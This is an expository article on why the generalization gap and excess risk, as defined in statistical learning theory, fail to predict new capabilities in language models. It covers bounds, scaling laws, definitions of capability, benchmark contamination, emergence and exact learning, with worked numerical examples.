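# Why the generalization gap and excess risk do not predict new capabilities

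## What do the generalization gap and excess risk measure?

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule learned from examples will also work on new ones. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved its central theorem in 1971, and machine learning takes much of its vocabulary from the theory, including the word "generalization". The generalization gap is the difference between a model's average error on fresh data and its average error on the data it learned from. A model generalizes well if this gap is small. Excess risk is the difference between the model's error on fresh data and the lowest error any predictor could reach.

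People who ask whether an AI system will generalize often want to know whether it will gain a new capability once it is larger or has trained for longer. Loosely, a new capability is the ability to do a kind of task that the system cannot do today. The generalization gap and excess risk are averages over one source of data, and neither formula contains a term for a kind of task. They may still carry some information about capabilities, but it is hard to judge how much without the exact definitions.

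### Risk, and two differences

Take a model h that receives an input x and returns a prediction, and let y be the correct answer. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each prediction. In classification the usual penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that the average loss is simply the error rate. Suppose that the pairs (x, y) come from some probability distribution P. The definitions, much as Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) give them in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, are then:

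- Risk, R(h): the expected loss of h on a pair drawn from P.
- Empirical risk, Rₙ(h): the average loss of h on its n training examples.
- Generalization gap: R(h) − Rₙ(h).
- Excess risk: R(h) − R(b), where b is the best predictor in the comparison.

Researchers cannot compute the risk exactly because they do not know P, so they estimate it by averaging the loss on examples kept out of training.

If a spam filter misfiles 2% of its training emails and 5% of all emails from the same source, its generalization gap is 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points. If even the best filter would misfile 3% of all emails from that source because some are ambiguous, the excess risk is 5 − 3 = 2 points. Excess risk also equals the gap plus the difference between training error and best error, here 3 + (2 − 3) = 2. The negative term means that the filter does better on its training emails than any filter could do on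 all emails from the source, because it has fitted accidents of that particular batch.

"Best" can mean the best model within some class, such as all the filters that one network design can express, or the best of all conceivable predictors, which statisticians call Bayes-optimal. If the 3% is the error rate of the best filter in the class and a Bayes-optimal filter would misfile only 1%, the excess risk is 2 points relative to the class and 4 points relative to all predictors. The theorems mostly concern excess risk relative to the class. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that whether the class contains a good model depends on what its designer knows about the domain, and that the analysis of this question remains informal.

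All of this assumes that training examples and new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution P. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. If spammers change their methods in May, a filter trained on April's mail still has a well-defined risk with respect to April's distribution, but the theorems give no guarantee about its performance on May's mail.

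### A bound on the gap

The simplest theorem about the gap concerns a finite class H of candidate models, and its proof takes three steps. The first step considers a single model h, chosen before seeing any data. Its n training losses are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean R(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, implies that the probability that their average differs from R(h) by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

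The second step deals with selection. A learning algorithm picks its model after seeing the data, so it may well pick one that was merely lucky on the training set. The remedy is to require that no model in H be off by more than ε. The probability that at least one of them is off cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, 2|H|e^(−2nε²), where |H| is the number of models. Third, set this sum equal to an allowed failure probability d and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − d, every model in H then satisfies

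gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/d)) / (2n) ).

For a million models, 10,000 examples and d = 0.05, ln|H| is 13.8 and ln(2/d) is 3.7. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.000875, and the square root is 0.0296, so the gap is at most about 3 percentage points. This limit depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, so a trillion models instead of a million raise it to about 4 points. Halving the limit requires four times as many examples.

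The same result bounds excess risk within the class. If we choose the model with the lowest training error, its true error can exceed its training error by up to ε. The best model's training error can also exceed its true error by up to ε, so the chosen model's true error is within 2ε of the best model's, or about 6 points here.

The bound holds for any distribution and does not depend on what the examples are about. For infinite classes, theorists replace ln|H| with a measure of capacity, such as the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

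### Random labels

Neural networks have so many adjustable weights that such bounds rule nothing out. One network in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) has 1,649,402 weights. If each takes 32 bits, the class contains 2 to the power of about 53 million models. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories), the formula then gives an upper bound on the gap of about 1,900 percentage points. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

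A defender of the classical account could reply that training only ever reaches a small and simple part of this huge class. Zhang and colleagues tested that reply by replacing the labels of the training images with random ones, which leaves nothing to learn, and training the same networks again. These are their results on CIFAR-10 with explicit regularization, the usual devices against overfitting, switched off:

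| Network | Labels | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | true | 100.0 | 85.75 | 14.25 |
| Inception (small version) | random | 100.0 | 9.78 | 90.22 |
| AlexNet | true | 100.0 | 76.07 | 23.93 |
| AlexNet | random | 99.82 | 9.86 | 89.96 |
| Three-layer perceptron | true | 100.0 | 52.39 | 47.61 |
| Three-layer perceptron | random | 100.0 | 10.48 | 89.52 |

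Each pair of rows has the same design, optimizer and near-perfect training accuracy, but the gap is far larger with random labels. A number computed from the design alone therefore cannot explain the small gap on true labels, because it would be the same for random labels. This rules out VC dimension as an explanation. It also rules out Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels and is near its maximum here.

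The theorems are still true. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that they have the form "if the class is simple, the gap is small", and that the converse does not follow. A complex class can also contain models with a small gap, but the theorems do not cover that case.

The two measures can also differ widely when a model fits its training data perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider noisy data, where even the Bayes-optimal predictor errs at some rate q. A model that fits such training data perfectly has zero training error and a true error of at least q, so its gap is at least q however much data there is. Its excess risk may still be close to zero. With q = 3%, a nearly ideal model of this kind would have a gap of 3 points, the same as the mediocre spam filter above.

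If the class does not determine the gap, some property of the individual trained model might. Candidates include the size of its weights, the margin by which it separates the categories, and sharpness, which is how steeply the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID*, trained image classifiers in more than 10,000 configurations and computed over 40 such measures from each trained model and its training data. They then checked whether higher values went with larger differences between training and test accuracy, on ordinary test images and on images that were corrupted or from another visual domain.

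No measure was reliable in every setting. Greater sharpness tended to go with a larger gap in networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but with a smaller gap in pretrained networks adapted to new visual domains. The networks were small to medium-sized, and Nakai and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results carry over to large transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each of these predictions was about a difference in accuracy on a fixed classification task.

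### What a language model's loss contains

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss at that position is −ln q, where q is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 nats when q is one half (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits) and 4.6 nats when q is 1%. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. The pretraining loss is the average over many positions, also called the cross-entropy. On held-out text, this average estimates the model's risk.

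Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "tea" three times out of four and "coffee" otherwise, while the model gives each a probability of one half. Its expected loss is 0.693 nats. A predictor that knew the true proportions would still be surprised now and then, and would pay ¾ × 0.288 + ¼ × 1.386 = 0.562 nats. The remaining 0.131 is the price of the model's mistaken probabilities. In general, for true probabilities p and model probabilities q,

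cross-entropy = −Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first term, H(p), is the entropy of the text, which is the average loss of a predictor whose probabilities match p exactly. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, which is never negative and is zero only when p and q are identical. For whole texts, both terms are averages over all the contexts that occur.

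No predictor can therefore have a lower loss than H(p). A model's excess risk over all predictors is its loss minus H(p), and this difference is exactly KL(p‖q). *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the same identity and equates H(p) with the Bayes-optimal loss. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) stresses that H(p) depends only on the data.

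Pretraining loss is thus excess risk plus a constant. If one model's expected loss is 0.1 nats lower than another's on the same text, its excess risk is also 0.1 nats lower, whatever the constant is. Critics of learning theory therefore sometimes overstate their case. Measured loss may have little to do with the classical bounds, but excess risk over all predictors predicts a model's abilities as well as loss does.

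We don't know how far a given model is from the lowest possible loss. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) were able to estimate this floor for small images, but reported that even the largest language models of the day gave no meaningful estimate for natural language. Later researchers have had to extrapolate. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a working value of 0.593 bits per byte of text, for predictions from 512 bytes of context. Under those settings, Kimi-K2-Base reached the lowest loss of any model, 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reached 0.682. The difference of 0.044 bits between the two models doesn't depend on where the floor is, but their excess risks do. With the working value, DeepSeek's excess risk is about twice Kimi's. If the true floor were just under 0.638, Kimi's would be almost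 zero.

### Scaling laws

Loss falls in a regular way as models grow, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters (the weights), D is the number of training tokens, and the other five symbols are constants that researchers fit to the final losses of many training runs. E stands for the entropy of natural text, so the other two terms make up the excess risk. One is due to the limited size of the model, and the other, the data term, is due to the limited amount of training text. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) uses β = 0.37. With that value, doubling the training text reduces the data term by about 23%, and halving the term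 takes 6.5 times as much text.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the formula is based on more than 400 trained models. Researchers have mainly used it to divide a computing budget between model size and training data. The resulting ratio was about 20 training tokens per parameter, so Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Reading E as the entropy of text requires the assumption, stated by Henighan and colleagues, that a transformer with unlimited data and size could reproduce the true distribution exactly. If it could not, E would also include the best transformer's loss above the entropy, and the two falling terms would add up to excess risk only relative to the best transformer. E also varies with the text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports fitted values of about 1.86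 for Wikipedia and 1.37 for Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written text, so a lower loss on one corpus than on another need not reflect a better model.

The law has weaknesses even as a predictor of loss. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual fitting procedure, which starts a numerical search from every point of a grid (4,500 points for the five constants) and keeps the best result. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that the two-variable formula fits the 245 original pairs of model size and data size relatively poorly, and recommends a small neural network or kernel regression instead. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's forecasts worsen as the difference in computing power between the fitted runs and the predicted run increases. These problems all concern the prediction of loss, measured in nats per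 token. Even a perfectly fitted formula would have no term for arithmetic or translation.

### Guarantees for language models

Scaling laws are descriptions of measured loss, with no proof behind them. For years nobody had a meaningful proven bound for a language model at all. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, whose first version dates from 2023, supplied one. They used a refinement of the finite-class bound in which every possible model h receives a weight w(h) before anyone looks at the data, with weights that sum to at most 1:

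gap ≤ Δ √( (ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/d)) / (2n) ).

Δ is the width of the range of possible losses. Setting every weight to 1/|H| recovers the earlier bound, apart from a factor of 2 inside a logarithm. If models with shorter descriptions get more weight instead, ln(1/w(h)) is roughly the compressed size of the model, so a network with a huge number of parameters can still have a good guarantee if it compresses well.

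Neighbouring tokens in text are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues counted whole documents as the independent draws. Because −ln q can grow without bound, they also mixed the model's probabilities with a small uniform share for every token, which caps the penalty. They then trained models, the largest with more than 800 million parameters, in a form that compresses extremely well. The resulting limits on loss per token and on the error rate in guessing the next token were better than random guessing, and larger models had better limits. Finzi and colleagues note that the method needs compression by a factor of more than 100, which damages the model so much that the guarantee applies to a model much worse than the ones people use.

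Finzi and colleagues avoided this by counting tokens instead of documents. They held each context fixed and asked how the loss would change if the next token were redrawn. In their worked example, for models with one parameter per 20 training tokens, the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token, compared with a training loss of about 2 and a random-guessing loss of about 11. They evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, an open family with public training data, and it tightened as the models grew. Larger models' losses vary less, and they rise less when the weights are rounded to a few bits.

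The improvement is more modest than the paper's title suggests, because the two largest terms in this version of the bound do not shrink with scale. A second version, based on an estimate of how much information passes from the data into the weights during training, keeps falling with scale but is looser at the sizes tested. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) takes a different approach and obtains bounds of 14.8 bits for GPT-2 Small and 13.6 bits for Gemma-2B, compared with 15.6 and 18.0 bits for random guessing. All these figures are upper limits. Finzi and colleagues remark that the observed gap is extremely small compared with the other parts of the loss when a language model goes through its data only once or a few times. Nearly all of such a model's excess risk therefore comes from its imperfect fit to the training text.

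The bound limits the generalization gap for single tokens in contexts taken from the training text. In their list of open problems, the researchers regard the step from single tokens to whole sequences as intuitive but not fully understood. They add that a guarantee about loss on natural text may be less relevant than one about the quality of what a model writes by itself.

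## What counts as a capability that was not in the training data?

A bound on average error always refers to one distribution of data, but people often claim that a language model has learned to do something new without specifying a distribution. They also use "capability" and "unseen" in several senses. "Capability" may mean a test score, a pattern of behaviour, or something closer to what philosophers call an ability. "Unseen" may mean that one particular question was missing from the training text or, more strongly, that nothing like it could have occurred there.

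### Scores, patterns and attempts

The most common definition is statistical. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who study how to transfer abilities from one model to another, define a capability using a distribution of questions, a distribution of prompts (the instructions and examples that accompany a question) and a metric such as accuracy. A model has the capability if its average score is significantly above a baseline and stays there under slight rewording. Apart from the rewording test, this definition has the same form as risk, but with a threshold and a distribution chosen to represent one kind of task.

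*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) classifies each task separately by the probability that the model solves it. A task is practically impossible for the model if this probability is below a tiny threshold, and reliably solvable if it is above a higher threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. The number of attempts matters because a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will almost always fail on a single attempt, but has a 72% chance (1 − 0.99^128) of getting at least one right answer in 128 attempts.

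A score can also be low for reasons unrelated to the task. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a model whose score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, fell by almost half to 25.14 after further training. The model often gave the right answer but kept writing after it, because the training run had left out the loss on the end-of-text token. Retraining on the same data with that loss restored gave a score of 66.44, higher than before the further training. Because 66.44 is the retrained model's score, it does not measure exactly how well the faulty model could reason, but 25.14 was clearly a poor measure of that ability.

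Li and colleagues define a capability as a stable pattern of behaviour across groups of similar questions. They group questions by the information supplied, the type of task, the operations needed and the required form of the answer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a related idea from psychological testing, in which a capability is a hidden quantity that explains and predicts success on tasks of varying difficulty. The paper also distinguishes capability from propensity, which is what a system tends to do.

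Philosophers have long analysed human abilities with a conditional, such as that a woman can swim provided that she would swim if she tried. By the corresponding definition, a language model can do X if there are some conditions (a prompt, sampling settings, tools) under which it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at X. "Attempt" does not imply a will here, and it can be tested by altering the input. The output should change when the alteration matters to X and stay the same when it does not.

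Suppose a prompt instructs the model to reply "80" to every question and then asks for 35 + 45. The reply is correct, but it is still 80 when 35 is changed to 36, so the model was not adding. An evaluator discards such replies, along with refusals, and computes the success rate on the rest. If few replies remain, that rate is weak evidence. The test is also hard to use for tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input matters.

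The same system can have a capability under one of these definitions and lack it under another. Suppose a model gets 96% of three-digit additions right when the numbers are written in digits. When they are written in words, it usually writes a paragraph about numbers instead of a sum, and gets 10% right. Suppose also that the threshold is 90%. By score, the model can add if the test uses only digits, but cannot if half the questions use words, because its average is then 53%. By the stable-pattern definition, it has the narrower capability of adding numbers written in digits. By the conditional definition, it can add, because the paragraphs are not attempts at a sum.

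Suppose instead that the model reached 96% by memorising the answers to the 1,000 sums in the test, out of 810,000 possible pairs of three-digit numbers. Its test score is the same, but under the other two definitions it does not have the capability, because it fails when someone changes a digit in a sum.

For comparisons with loss, the most practical choice is to define a capability by a score and the conditions under which it was measured. Under this definition, a model has a capability if it reliably scores above a stated baseline on a kind of task, under stated conditions of prompting and sampling. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) lists the details an evaluator should fix, including the exact version of the system, the randomness of its sampling, its tools and its limit on tokens or queries.

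The conditions also affect whether a capability counts as new. Balasubramanian and colleagues call a capability latent if prompting or an intervention on the model's internal activations can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. In one of their experiments, such an intervention raised a model's accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, from 8.0% to 20.1% without training. When a change of prompt brings out a latent capability, it may be new to users, but the model already had it. It is much easier to prove that a capability is latent than that it is absent, because one successful prompt proves it is latent, but however many prompts fail, another might have worked.

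### Three senses of "unseen"

Suppose a model has learned from text that contains thousands of worked sums, but not 472 + 385. Learning theory covers this kind of unseen question. Its fresh data are further draws from the training distribution P, which can repeat training examples. If a program draws 10,000 training sums at random from the 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, about 1.2% of later draws will repeat one of them, and the risk includes these repeats.

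A whole task can also be missing from the training data while its component skills are present. The training text might explain Roman numerals and teach ordinary multiplication, but contain no exercises in multiplying Roman numerals, such as XIV × VI = LXXXIV. If P gives such exercises a small probability and the sample happened to include none, they count towards the risk only in proportion to that probability. A test made up entirely of such exercises comes from a different distribution, so a bound on the gap under P does not bound the error rate on that test.

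Finally, the inputs may have probability zero under P. If the program that generates the training sums uses only numbers below 1,000, it can never produce 4,812 + 1,377. The formula for risk then has no term for that sum, and a model could get every sum of four-digit numbers wrong and still have the lowest possible risk. Clear examples are harder to find in natural text, because nobody can write down the distribution of everything people might publish. A manual for a programming language invented after data collection ended is probably the closest example.

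The Roman numerals and the four-digit sums are closer to what people usually mean by a new capability. A model may well handle both, but the theory does not guarantee it. Success would have to come from something else, such as the method of addition the model has learned.

### Contamination

Claiming that a task was unseen requires knowing what the training data contained. Contamination is the presence of test material in that data, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a simple check for it. One question in GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, contains the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model receives only "Jerica is" and continues with exactly the remaining words, it has very likely memorised the question.

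This check detects only verbatim copies. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that even after developers remove every exact copy, the training text can still contain paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data that point towards the answer.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3, a language model, for semantic duplicates of test questions. A semantic duplicate is a training example that, in different words, poses the same task as a test question, poses a more general one, or supplies the key idea. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from later training stages. They found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for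 every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in one of the training sets, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

The figures for duplicates need care because a language model judged a hundred or more candidates for each problem. A judge that wrongly accepted 5% of pairs would almost certainly accept at least one false match among a hundred candidates, so the result depends heavily on a second check, in which a stronger model re-examined the accepted pairs. The definition of a duplicate is also broad. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code is likely to contain such a function. Still, solving an ordinary exercise like this is poor evidence that a model performed an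 unseen task, even if the exercise's wording is new.

Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half, which the duplicates did not cover. Accuracy did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles, but this comparison is weak. The model scored 28% there, and random guessing gives about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard for any improvement to show. In another experiment, only 4 in 10,000 training items were duplicates, the rate they estimate for real training data, and accuracy on held-out MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. They call such gains shallow generalization. These results are good by the standards of learning theory, because the model improved on new questions from the same source, but they give little reason to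 expect success on a different kind of task.

Contamination can also be mistaken for an effect of scale. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately added test questions to the pretraining text. The leaked questions helped larger models more, and helped more when they were repeated more often, although long training on other text could weaken or even reverse the effect. So when large models pass a test that small ones fail, they may have gained a new ability, or they may have benefited more from leaked questions.

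For most commercial models, outsiders cannot tell whether a task was in the training data, so the claim that it was absent is usually an assumption. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that eight companies met none of its five criteria for openness about training data, which include disclosing the data's size and composition. Researchers can try to infer from a model's probabilities whether it has seen a given text, but *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that these signals can be weak in modern models and that small changes of wording can change the result.

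### Differences in kind

Much of the interest in new capabilities comes from the idea that they are qualitatively new, not just higher scores on an old scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave this idea its most influential form. The paper starts with Jacob Steinhardt's definition of emergence, based on a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, as when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". It then defines an emergent ability as one that is not present in smaller models but is present in larger ones. Performance stays near random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it, as with three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family.

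This definition compares models with one another and does not mention the training data, so an ability can be emergent even if the smaller models also trained on thousands of examples of the task. Wei and colleagues separately claim that the tasks they survey are not explicitly part of pretraining, but contamination makes this hard to verify. The definition also does not specify how to measure whether an ability is present. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under right-or-wrong scoring but improves steadily under a finer measure.

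Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue for judging emergence by a standard from the study of complex systems rather than by suddenness or surprise. For example, a physicist can predict the flow of a liquid from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, without following every molecule. The liquid's properties are emergent because this much shorter description still predicts its behaviour.

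They would therefore say that a language model shows emergence only if its success at a task comes with a new internal description of this kind, one that compresses the details and that the model uses to produce its answers. The improvement need not be abrupt, and abruptness alone isn't enough, because an ordinary computer program may also fail until its last loop is in place and then suddenly work.

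Their best candidate is a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of legal moves and formed an internal representation of the board. They doubt even this example because another study interpreted the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network relied on the representation to predict legal moves.

The standard is this strict because it is connected with generalization, which Krakauer and colleagues define as success on tasks or in situations that "differ qualitatively from the system's prior experiences or training". They contrast this with the VC dimension and the "probably approximately correct" framework, which includes the finite-class bound. They say those tools are for analysing generalization in stationary environments, where the source of the data does not change, whereas people often cope with radically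 different environments. Compressed descriptions could explain how people do this. For example, the inverse-square law describes gravity and, by analogy, electric charge and sound.

The contrast is fair to the theory, but "differ qualitatively" is incomplete as a definition without some measure of difference. People could reasonably disagree about whether four-digit addition differs in kind from three-digit addition. The internal standard is also hard to apply, because researchers seldom know how a large model performs a task. Someone who only needs working code has no reason to care how the model produces it, but the method matters more for prediction. A model's success at one task is evidence about others if it uses one description for all of them, but not if it has learned a separate trick for each.

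### What a forecast would have to contain

A useful predictor of new capabilities would have to identify which ability will appear and at what model size, amount of computation or loss. A prediction that larger models will do more things is too vague to be proved wrong. A useful prediction would also have to come while every existing model still fails at the task, because once some models have begun to succeed, the forecaster is only extrapolating from their results.

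Wei and colleagues describe a case that shows how hard it is to forecast a new capability. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When shown a single example, even the largest GPT-3 model, which took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be at fault, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later succeeded without any such redesign, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations. A good forecaster would have named this test in advance and predicted success somewhere within that roughly eightfold increase.

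For six other tasks that looked emergent, Wei and colleagues measured the models' loss on the correct answers and found that it was already falling in small models whose accuracy was close to chance. They add that this did not let them predict the scale at which accuracy would rise. Unlike these losses, the generalization gap and excess risk on general text are not specific to a task, so a forecaster who started from either would also need a rule that connects its values to particular abilities. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a theory of which tasks models will master simply by being larger and which require a qualitative change inside the network.

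## How can average error be almost zero while a capability is missing?

The expected generalization gap can be zero for a useless language model as well as for the best possible one. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats on every token, so its average loss is the same on training text and fresh text, and its gap is exactly zero. A predictor that knew the true probabilities of all text would also have an expected gap of zero, because it would not depend on which texts were in the training sample.

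### Text that the model sees only once

Ordinary pretraining is similar, because developers often use each piece of text only once. When the model is trained on its thousandth batch, its weights depend only on the previous 999. If the batches are independent draws from P, the thousandth is independent of those weights, so the model's average loss on it, measured before the weights change, is an unbiased estimate of the risk. The training loss curve is therefore almost the same as the held-out loss curve.

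The model's loss could be somewhat lower on text it has already learned from than on new text, but, as Finzi and colleagues remarked, this gap is extremely small after one or a few passes. During such a run, the loss may fall from 10.8 nats to about 2 while the model learns spelling, grammar and perhaps three-digit addition. If the later batches contain little arithmetic, the model may forget how to add, but the gap stays close to zero throughout the run.

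A large gap is more informative, because a model that gets nearly all its training sums right but nearly all new sums wrong cannot add.

### Rare skills in an average

Excess risk does separate the uniform guesser from a good model: the guesser's is 8.8 nats higher than that of a model whose loss is 2 nats. But excess risk is an average over every position in the text, and a particular skill is irrelevant at most of them. If a skill matters at a fraction f of positions and lowers the loss there by g nats, acquiring it lowers the average loss by f × g.

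Suppose, with invented numbers, that f is one in a million and g is 5 nats, which is what a model gains by raising the probability of the right token from 0.6% to 90%. The average loss then falls by 0.000005 nats. A model could gain just as much by improving its predictions by 0.0001 nats on a common type of word that makes up 5% of the text, so models with identical loss can differ in what they can do. Many rare skills together could still visibly lower the loss, but the total would not be enough to tell which ones the model had acquired.

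Detecting the one skill by measuring loss on general text would also be impractical. If two versions of a model differ on all other tokens only by random noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 nats, the standard error of the average difference over n tokens is 0.5/√n. Reducing that error to half the size of the effect takes 40 billion tokens. On a test containing only tokens that require the skill, a handful of questions would reveal the difference.

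Excess risk limits how badly a model can do on rare material. The KL divergence is never negative in any context, so good predictions elsewhere cannot cancel out poor ones. If the excess risk is e and a fraction f of positions require the skill, the average shortfall at those positions is at most e/f. For a skill that matters once in a million tokens, an excess risk of 0.01 nats gives a limit of 10,000 nats, which is far too high to show whether the model has the skill. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 nats would require an excess risk of at most 0.0000001 nats, and nobody knows the entropy of text precisely enough to check that.

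### Two rules that almost always agree

The error rate can be calculated exactly for a much smaller task. A model receives two whole numbers, each written with m binary digits (bits), and has to answer 1 if the left number is greater than or equal to the right one and 0 otherwise. A model that has learned "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to" is wrong only when the numbers are equal. For random pairs this happens with probability 2^(−m), because the right number has 2^m equally likely values and only one matches the left number.

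With m = 20, the probability that a random pair is equal is 1 in 1,048,576, so the model with the wrong rule errs less than once per million random questions on average. This is also its excess risk, because the correct rule makes no errors. A training set of 100,000 random pairs has only a 9% chance of containing an equal pair. If it contains none, the model makes no training errors, and its generalization gap is also below one in a million. Yet the model is wrong on all 1,048,576 equal pairs. Equal pairs need not be rare in use, either. Some customers spend exactly what they have, so a program that checks whether an account balance covers a payment will have to compare equal amounts.

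Both rules are simple linear classifiers. Each computes a weighted sum of the bits, which equals the left number minus the right one, and answers 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. The threshold is 0 for "at least" and 1 for "greater than". Each rule answers 1 about half the time, and every possible input is equally likely to be drawn. So if a learner confuses the two rules, the cause cannot be that they are complex, that one answer is much more common than the other, or that some inputs could never appear.

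### Exact learning

Exact learning is learning judged by correctness on every valid input. Its loss is the worst case rather than the average:

worst-case loss of h = the maximum over all valid x of ℓ(h(x), t(x)),

where t is the true rule. With a penalty of 0 or 1, the worst-case loss is 0 if h is right on every valid input and 1 if it is wrong on even one. The "greater than" model has an average loss of 0.00000095 and a worst-case loss of 1. A model with a worst-case loss of 0 would have zero risk under any distribution of valid inputs, so exact learning is the most extreme form of out-of-distribution generalization. In the 1980s Dana Angluin developed a theory of exact learning in which the learner can ask for the answer to an input of its choice, or for a counterexample to its current guess.

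A learner that receives only random examples is much less able to identify the correct rule. Let p be the probability that a random input falls in the disagreement region of two candidate rules, which is the set of inputs where they differ. The central theorem is that, for at least one of the two candidates, any learner with fewer than 1/(2p) random examples has at least a 25% chance of returning the wrong rule when that candidate is correct.

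The proof uses samples in which no example falls in the disagreement region. The chance of drawing n such examples is (1 − p)^n, which is at least 1 − np and therefore more than one half if n is below 1/(2p). The two rules give identical answers on such a sample, so the learner cannot determine which rule produced the data, and the model it returns can match at most one of them. The learner's chances of failing under each of the two rules therefore add up to at least one half, so at least one of those chances is 25% or more.

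These are the values for the comparison task:

| Bits per number | Error rate of the wrong rule | Random examples below which the theorem applies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 128 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.05 million | 524,288 |
| 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 2.1 billion |
| 64 | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The same problem is trivial if we measure average error. A learner restricted to the two rules, one of which is correct, needs no examples to get its error rate below one in a million (for m = 20), because either rule achieves that. Even a learner that can choose any linear classifier on d bits needs only about d² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to get its error rate below 1/d.

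For a larger class of rules, p is the smallest disagreement between any two of them, so a single pair of nearly identical rules makes the whole class hard to learn exactly. In an extreme case, one rule always outputs 0 and another outputs 1 only when all d input bits are zero. With d = 100, the theorem applies to any sample of fewer than about 6 × 10²⁹ examples. A random draw can produce every possible input, so poor coverage by the training distribution, a common explanation for failures on unusual inputs, does not apply here.

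### Learners without a preference

The theorem guarantees failure on one of the two rules but does not determine which. A program that always returns "at least" succeeds without any examples if that is the true rule.

An extension of the theorem shows that learners with two particular symmetries must fail on both rules, not just one. A learner has label symmetry if reversing every answer in its training data reverses all its predictions. It has symbol symmetry if it initially treats the input symbols as interchangeable, so that swapping 0s and 1s in every input produces the same model with those symbols swapped. Swapping 0s and 1s in two binary numbers reverses their order, which turns "at least" into "at most". Reversing the answers then turns "at most" into "greater than". The two rules are therefore equally hard on random pairs for a learner with both symmetries. Since it must fail on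 one of them at least 25% of the time, it must fail on each at least that often.

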